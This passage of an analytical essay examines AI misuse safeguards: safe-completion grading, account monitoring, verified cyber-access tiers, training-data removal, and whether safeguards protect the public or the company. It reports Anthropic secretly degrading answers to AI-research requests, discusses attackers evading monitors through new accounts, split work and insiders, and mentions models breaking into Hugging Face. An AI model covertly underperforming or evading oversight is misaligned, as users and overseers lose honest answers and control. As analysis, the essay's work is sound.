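| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Instructions with some key values missing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Safety standards to follow and questions for the supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Full instructions get no reward, however helpful they are, and a flat refusal gets little, so the model learns to give the most useful answer that the policy permits.

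The formula's weakness is that the answer that leaks some of the instructions scores higher than the flat refusal. This doesn't matter as long as the model can find a better safe answer. But for some requests no useful safe answer exists, and the formula may then favour a mildly unsafe answer over a refusal. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. They think these extra failures were probably of low severity, which would fit this explanation.

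OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse if a request sought instructions for wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not coach someone through stealing a car. The request still matters in one respect. If users say they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give them even information it would give to anyone else.

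### How much safer the answers were

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first product trained with safe-completions, although those two models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and a language model graded four answers to each.

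In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while answers to harmless and malicious prompts stayed about as safe as before. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts, but some of that difference may be because it is a better model.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent of those from the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30 per cent.

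In biology, too, the gain was mainly in helpfulness. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment was no safer than its counterpart, but scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7 per cent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

The helpfulness scale gives a flat refusal one point and a refusal with safety advice two, so a model can raise its score by adding advice while still refusing. The test prompts also came from ordinary users, most of whom were presumably not trying to get around the training. An attacker could combine several permitted answers, as in the decomposition attacks, and grading each answer separately would not detect this.

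Grading the answer works best when an honest user can do without the dangerous part. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 refused to give the numbers and instead offered safety standards, a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template with the values left blank. This is good advice for a curious user, but a licensed pyrotechnician who needs to calculate the circuit still has to look the numbers up elsewhere.

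The hospital administrator has the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 may instead offer a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version of React, or rules for detecting signs of an attack in the site's logs. These are enough for many defenders, but only a working exploit would prove to the hospital's managers that an outsider could get in, and an attacker could use the same exploit just as effectively.

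### Evidence that builds up in an account

When one exchange is too little evidence, a provider can wait for more. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of suspicious request. After one such request, the odds that the sender is an attacker are still only about 1 in 10,000. If each request were independent evidence, five would multiply the original odds by 100,000 and make them roughly even, which could justify an investigation that one request would not.

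The requests are not independent, though. A penetration tester sends suspicious requests all day, so the first few mostly indicate the user's profession and the next hundred add little. The monitor needs to look for something that testers and intruders do differently. In the logs that OALABS recovered, the clearest sign was that the attacker wanted to make money from stolen data, but this appeared after the theft.

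Monitoring is therefore slow by nature, and a ban at the end of it only helps if the attacker has trouble coming back. Suppose a provider takes T days to detect and close an abusive account, and the attacker takes g days to get a new one. The attacker has access for this share of the time:

T / (T + g)

If detection takes 10 days and getting a new account takes 2, the attacker has access 83 per cent of the time. Detecting abuse twice as fast reduces this only to 71 per cent. If getting a new account took 30 days, it would fall to 25 per cent, even without faster detection. The formula can understate the attacker's access, because an attacker who opens the next account in advance loses no time. When Anthropic closed the accounts of the platform behind the chikungunya grant application, the operator was back within days.

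Monitoring also requires the provider to store what customers write. For the newest Mythos model, the default is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security team's conversations may contain passwords, client names and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so attackers have a reason to steal the stored copy. But if the provider deletes it after 30 days, it may never connect the parts of an attack spread over three months.

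Under Anthropic's planned compromise, customers would store their own logs and normally review any alarms themselves. This should work reasonably well against a customer's rogue employee, but much less well if the customer is a front for attackers, because the attackers would be reviewing their own alarms.

Anthropic's five biology cases showed that even a long record may not establish what somebody intended. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, made a stronger claim about intent than Anthropic's report did. Scientists doing legitimate work therefore have reason to worry about being monitored, even if nobody ever blocks them.

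### Checking who is asking

Providers can make new accounts harder to get by checking applicants. So far, they have reserved thorough checks for trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

A check on identity and employment can exclude attackers whose requests look ordinary to a text filter. Suppose 10,000 people want help with writing exploits and 100 of them are attackers who write exactly like everyone else. However many requests a text filter blocks, 1 per cent of those it lets through will come from attackers. A check that admits 90 per cent of the legitimate applicants and 2 per cent of the attackers would let in 8,910 legitimate users and 2 attackers, or about 1 attacker in 4,500 users. It would also turn away 990 legitimate applicants. These rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

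The schemes have grown quickly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, started in April 2026 with about 50 members. By the summer it was expanding to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also began as a limited pilot, but in April OpenAI was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Both companies considered their models risky, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), but OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available to defenders, while Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for that.

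Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that includes the December 2026 requirements, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
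| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Smaller firms can instead show a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

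No tier permits extortion, physical damage or attacks that take a service offline. According to the page, the safeguards may still block some permitted work by approved users. The page gives target times for decisions but not how many applicants succeed.

Under these rules, the hospital administrator could get part of what the public model refuses. Defense Access covers confirming that the portal's flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. To get that, the hospital would need its own testing team and proof of a proper security programme. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. If the hospital relies on outside testers, their firm has to apply and get a further approval before using Claude on a client's systems. Anthropic still has only the applicant's word that tests are approved, but it has identified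 the organisation and can cut off its access.

### What OpenAI unlocks

OpenAI publishes more about how approval changes what a model will do. GPT-5.5 wrote the React exploit for a verified defender, along with documentation and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined when the user then asked it to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, wrote a program for attacking the live website and used it to break into a local test server.

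In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without its usual filters. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to do more specialised security work and refuse less of it.

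OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how many advanced requests each version completes, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

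Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. A provider that wants to let verified users do such work therefore has to train a second, more permissive model as well as check identities. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only advanced work. It does not measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with incident response or malware analysis, the uses OpenAI recommends it for.

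Some evidence suggests that unlocked models are useful to defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. OpenAI also says the model found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater privileges. But a thief with the same account could have found these flaws first.

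Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to a small number of approved customers in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce accidents in which an agent accesses the wrong system. It helps less against misuse, because the person who sets the scope may be lying about it.

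Biologists have separate schemes. Anthropic offers advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cybersecurity does not relax its biology safeguards. This is sensible, because a certificate in penetration testing does not show why a person is studying viruses. OpenAI limits its life-science programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. It acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

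### What a verified name proves

Verified accounts are attractive to steal because an attacker with one gets everything its tier allows until somebody notices, whereas a filter's mistake releases only one answer. Anthropic requires organisations to attest to security controls, and from 15 December 2026 it will require even the lowest tier to use login methods that resist phishing. It will also ban long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use, which people often leave in code by accident. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

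False credentials are a harder problem. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. This should stop most criminals but may not stop an intelligence service, which has the money and patience to run a real company that meets every requirement.

A real identity also doesn't guarantee good intentions. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Ivins would have passed almost any credential check. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were also working scientists, so confirming their profession would not have resolved the company's concern. Limiting the number of users helps a little, and Anthropic allows only members of the named team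 to use the two higher tiers.

The checks also exclude people who would use the tools well. An independent researcher who writes exploits to report flaws can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A self-taught tester in a new firm may have neither the certificates nor the year of registration. OpenAI considers, among other factors, how far an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity as a whole, which probably favours large companies.

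Nationality can matter as well. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation may not get access, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but a hospital under a repressive government needs protection from hackers as much as any other, and its staff did not choose the government.

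When a provider verifies users rather than only filtering their requests, it also influences which security firms can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point and says that access to models now brings an advantage that used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, but the company makes the decision and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

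Verification also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic normally requires data retention and human review of automated safety alerts for members of its programme, so it can link a person's passport to everything they have asked. For most employees this is little different from being monitored at work, but a researcher who investigates a government's spyware may reasonably not want any company to hold such a record.

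### Banks and DNA suppliers

Banks have checked their customers for much longer than AI companies have. In most countries the law requires banks to verify customers' identities, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. This has not ended money laundering, since criminals use shell companies and borrow other people's accounts. Banks have also closed the accounts of honest customers, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them cost more than their business brought in. Small security firms and foreign researchers could easily lose access to AI models in the same way.

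A bank has two advantages over an AI provider. It can see where the money goes, whereas a provider may never learn whose server a customer attacks with a finished exploit. The authorities also receive reports from many banks and can piece together a scheme that no single bank would recognise. If an attacker divides work between Claude and GPT, each company sees only part of it.

The closest comparison in biology is with companies that make DNA to order. Many of them compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and look more closely at the customer if they find a match. They ship a physical product to an address, and most of their customers never order anything that needs further checking. An AI provider doing the same would have to treat a large part of ordinary biology as a match.

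DNA screening also gives society another chance to stop someone after a chatbot has answered a question it shouldn't have. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in this screening and in the US rules for risky research. Closing them would also protect against people who never used a chatbot, and would not require a model to work out anyone's intentions.

### Leaving the knowledge out

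A provider does not have to decide which users to trust with dangerous knowledge if its model never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training data for words associated with biological threats, then used a classifier to choose which of the matching documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

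The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted this training over ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

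The same experiments confirmed that the filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it into the prompt. Much of the removed material came from public sources, so a model that can search the web might find it again. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from related science, and tests on models this small cannot rule that out.

The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests, but some of what they failed to answer is knowledge that virologists use. Like a filter on requests, a filter on training data restricts vaccine researchers and weapon makers alike, and no verification scheme can give the researchers access to information the model lacks.

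Removing knowledge should work worse in cybersecurity than in biology. A model may not learn how to grow a particular virus if its training data leaves out the procedure. But the ability to find flaws in software comes largely from understanding software, which developers want to keep. OpenAI's results fit this. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had special training in attack techniques, did better than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on some hacking tests, but Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns.

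Moonshot tried removal on a much larger scale. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, but the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so the new one kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained, or about five sixths of the improvement.

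Defenders who use the model lose the same 9.5 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what attackers can use instead. If one company leaves the material out of training, that does little when others publish equally good models trained on it. A provider could train one model with the material for vetted users and another without it for the public, but training them separately would be expensive. Anthropic only has to train once because Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, but everything that makes Fable safer than Mythos disappears if those weights ever leak.

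### Combining the measures

A provider can combine these measures, as OpenAI does when it gives the public a safe-completion and gives a verified defender the exploit. If verification admitted 2 in 100 attackers and monitoring then missed 1 in 10 of those, only 2 in 1,000 would get past both. That calculation assumes that the two measures fail independently, but the most worrying attackers make them fail together. For example, a dishonest employee of a real testing firm passes the identity check and sends requests that look like ordinary work to a monitor.

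| Measure | What the provider observes | Who is wrongly excluded | How an attacker might respond | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion | The answer the model gives | People who need the exact detail, such as a pyrotechnician or penetration tester | Combine several permitted answers | Only until someone trains it away |
| Account monitoring | Activity over days or weeks | Professionals whose normal work looks suspicious, and customers who cannot let a provider keep their data | Open new accounts or divide the work among several | No |
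| Verification | Identity, employer and security controls | Independent researchers, new firms and people in some countries | Take over an approved account or work through an insider | No |
| Removal from training | The training data, and nothing about the user | Everyone with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge | Supply the missing material or use another model | Largely, though enough retraining can restore the knowledge |

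## Are safeguards protection or public relations?

A provider decides which safeguards to pay for, and its interests differ from the public's. Critics suspect that AI companies mainly want to avoid embarrassing screenshots, lawsuits and regulation. These priorities could follow from who bears the consequences when a safeguard fails, without any dishonesty by the company.

Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to write letters that cheat 1,000 people out of 5,000 dollars each. The victims lose 5 million dollars, but they rarely learn which chatbot wrote the letters. If a journalist traces one case to the provider and the bad publicity costs it 100,000 dollars, a provider that cared only about profit would spend at most that much to prevent all 1,000 frauds. Now suppose the chatbot writes a racist poem, and a screenshot of it costs the provider a million dollars in lost customers. The poem does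 far less damage than the frauds, yet the same provider would spend up to ten times as much to prevent it. Refusing requests would also be an easy way for it to look careful, because most of the harm from a refusal falls on the person refused.

On the opposing view, companies build safeguards because they fear what people could do with their models. They also have selfish reasons to prevent the worst harm, since investigators would try hard to trace an epidemic or a blackout to its source. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). For harm on that scale, protecting the company requires much the same safeguards as protecting the public.

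A selfish motive therefore doesn't make a safeguard useless, and a sincere one doesn't make it work. The two accounts differ in what they predict when the company's interests and the public's diverge:

| Question | If safeguards mainly protect the public | If safeguards mainly protect the company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company accept costs that customers dislike? | Yes, when the danger is great enough | Only until important customers object |
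| What makes it stricter? | Evidence of severe harm | Publicity or political pressure |
| Who checks its claims? | Outsiders who publish their own results | Testers whose results the company selects |
| Which failures does it publish? | Those that matter most to the public | Those it can explain or can't hide |
| What happens when rivals loosen their rules? | It keeps its own | It loosens them too |

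### Costs to the company

Users' anger is weak evidence that a safeguard costs the company money. When Fable 5 passes a biologist's question to a weaker model, Anthropic loses money only if the biologist then uses its products less.

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It had also kept Mythos-level abilities from the general public since April. But Anthropic may have given up less by waiting than it seems. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) shared the company's concern about misuse, but thought it probably also lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. Capacity was still a problem in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity.

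The 30-day retention rule provides the clearest evidence of lost business. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Anthropic could keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the policy. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model at all because storing their data with Anthropic would have broken privacy rules.

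Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue this cost. Gizmodo reported payment data from 70,000 businesses showing that Fable 5 accounted for just 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, but it attributed the low share to the model's price. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that slow by the company's standards and lists data retention among the causes, along with unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

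Anthropic dropped the retention rule for many business customers less than three months after introducing it. It had spoken with more than 100 of them, and OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it would monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic says its replacement protects privacy and detects misuse just as well. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep the records on their own servers. For nearly three months before that, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, and so without the history Anthropic had called necessary for catching sophisticated attacks.

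The replacement also moves work to the customer, who has to find staff to review the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank with a large security team may handle them well, but a smaller firm might leave them unread.

This looks like a company that keeps a safeguard until large customers object. Biologists have also complained since June, but most of their professional work still goes to a weaker model. A reasonable defence of this difference is that an established bank is less likely than an anonymous account to be a front for attackers. However, Anthropic itself had found that thieves misused business customers' stolen credentials, and that it could hardly detect this without monitoring traffic.

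Anthropic has kept its limits on military use despite much more serious consequences. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers delaying or forgoing purchases. A public stand on principle can also attract customers and staff, but a company concerned mainly with avoiding trouble would probably have given in.

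Companies also lose potential sales by holding models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies spoke to Axios for the article. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work and put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold after its models broke into Hugging Face.

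These decisions are costly, but they mostly concern models that people cannot control, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse. A company can also profit from a model it doesn't sell by using it for its own research. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

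### Severity or publicity

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's developer is Elon Musk's company xAI. After an international outcry, X limited the function to paying subscribers. Days later, with regulators in several countries investigating, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

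The company could have foreseen this misuse, because apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. A request to undress someone in a photograph is also much easier to recognise than a phishing email, and blocking all such edits of real people would barely affect legitimate users. The harm began with the first such picture, but the company restricted the function only after the scandal, and its first restriction left the function available to anyone who paid. Publicity explains the timing of the restrictions much better than the severity of the harm does.

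By contrast, no public scandal prompted Anthropic's biology block, which the company introduced partly in response to its own test results. It had announced no comparable new classifiers for misinformation or psychological manipulation, where independent tests later found the Fable models weakest. A company worried mainly about bad publicity would probably have chosen differently, because ordinary users are far more likely to post an offensive answer than a virology protocol.

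The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added after the export controls in June is harder to explain by severity. Anthropic maintained that the bypass exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", yet it blocked the technique to its users' detriment. Alberto infers in *Fable is Back* that the company will prioritize keeping the government happy, because users provide money and may be annoyed, but the government can shut the product down.

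His further claim that the dispute was never about the flaw goes beyond the evidence, since the officials' concern about the safeguards was plausible. He also doubted that the public would ever again get a model without such a cap on its abilities. Fable 5.1 later relaxed some restrictions on searching for vulnerabilities, which suggests that the pressure on Anthropic to be strict was at least partly temporary. Still, judging by Anthropic's own account of the danger, political pressure made this safeguard stricter than the severity of the danger required.

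### Safeguards against competitors

Fable 5 launched with two safeguards that also protect Anthropic's business. One blocks distillation, and the other limits help with developing advanced language models.

The safety argument for blocking distillation is fairly strong. If a rival copies Fable's abilities into an open-weight model, anyone can use them without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic gives this reason and says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude in authoritarian countries. But its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. That ban covers even rivals with excellent safeguards, so it goes further than the safety argument requires, as one would expect if it also protected sales.

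The dispute at Fable 5's launch was about the other safeguard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the system card on this safeguard. Anthropic feared that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. When someone asked for help with, for example, the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 would give a worse answer than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

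The system could secretly rewrite the prompt. It could also add a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or use a small set of additional parameters trained to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It disclosed the measure in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

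Readers found the policy of covert limits within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that the limits could also affect people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

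Anthropic apologised the next day, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Lambert credited the company for responding quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, also welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

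Secrecy can improve security, because an attacker who doesn't know about a block has no reason to rephrase the request. But that argument would apply even more strongly to weapons and hacking, where Anthropic told users when it switched models. It hid only the measure that most directly affected competitors. Users also can't complain about a limit they don't know exists, so the company would have learned little about its false positives. Researchers might have published results without knowing that the model's responses had been limited.

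Howard's objection is harder to answer than the complaint about secrecy, because making the safeguard visible doesn't change who may use the model for AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The safeguard therefore restricts outsiders in the activity that Anthropic expects to decide the competition. The company can reply that it has safeguards which others lack, but then it could offer full access to developers who meet a published safety standard. Without such an exception, the measure seems to protect Anthropic's commercial lead at least as much as it protects the public.

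### Who checks the claims

According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic has worked with several independent testers, including the British and American government institutes (AISI and CAISI) and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. After the export controls, the company also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks.

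This is real outside testing, but the public often learns the results from the company. For example, CAISI's judgement that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong appeared in Anthropic's announcement. Readers can't learn from a short favourable verdict which attacks the testers tried or how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked. AISI's published studies are more useful because they describe the methods and give the time each attack took.

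Companies voluntarily publish some of their failures. Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak and Fable 5.1's greater readiness to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation, and OpenAI's researchers disclosed the drawback of safe-completion training. Companies that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to include these results, although candour can also improve a reputation.

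Anthropic did not publish the rate of additional false alarms from its June classifier, the catch rates for its August biology update or the rejection rate for verified access. With those figures, outsiders could judge whether a safeguard justified the burden it placed on legitimate users. A company with good results would benefit from publishing them, so the omission is mildly suspicious, though catch rates could also help attackers find weak points.

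The *AI Safety Index* is an independent rating of companies' safety practices, graded by a panel of experts for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The graders relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so the grades are useful evidence of how much a company has committed to and disclosed, but weak evidence of whether its filters stop attackers.

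### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues made the public relations charge more precise in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the term for presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety. For example, a company might announce that its new model scores higher on a test of truthfulness, even though any larger model would have done so without additional safety work.

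To find out which safety tests allow this, the researchers collected the scores of dozens of models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. For n models without ties, this rank correlation is

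1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. Two models differ by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could climb such a safety ranking just by building more capable models.

Many of the safety tests, including a widely used test of truthfulness, correlated highly with general capability. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on goals separable from general capability.

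The public may still benefit when the correlation is high. A more knowledgeable model may give fewer false medical answers, whatever the company's reason for building it. The high correlation means only that the company shouldn't credit its safety work for the improvement.

This criticism applies much less to filters against misuse. AISI's competition showed that more capable models are only slightly harder to jailbreak, so companies can't get strong safeguards just by making better models. A company can still mislead people about its filters by testing them against easy attacks or leaving out false positives, but Ren and colleagues measured a different problem. A company could also describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with AI research. People sometimes call this safetywashing too, though it falls outside the paper's definition.

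### When rivals loosen their rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

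Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision, and in February 2026 the company went further by dropping its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. That commitment was its best-known safety promise and covered dangerous models in general, not just misuse. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

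The companies have a serious argument for such provisions. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may face the same danger, with the careless developer in the lead. But every company can consider itself the careful one and point to the others when it loosens a rule, so the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. OpenAI has promised a public announcement, which would at least let outsiders see this happening.

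Companies can also loosen a safeguard under competitive pressure without invoking any such provision. When Anthropic ended mandatory retention for business customers, it cited their feedback. OpenAI's announcement the month before probably strengthened those customers' negotiating position, because they could switch providers. By contrast, Anthropic has kept Fable's hacking and biology classifiers through several months of competition from less restrictive models, though it has narrowed them.

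Rules that apply to every company would reduce this pressure. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its safeguards exist mainly to prevent regulation. Critics may answer that established companies like rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus's position on slowing down AI development as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with the remaining measures depending on the whole industry.

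### What the law rewards

American states have started to require some of what companies used to promise voluntarily.

| Law | Main requirements for large developers of frontier models | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
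| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly reward documented safeguards. Under SB 53, a company writes the framework it must follow, so a developer that keeps modest rules is in a better legal position than one that sometimes breaks ambitious ones. This gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages exaggeration but doesn't require any particular filter to work.

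The California law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $5,000 each fall far below that threshold. The law therefore adds little incentive to prevent the kind of misuse that the company already has the least incentive to prevent.

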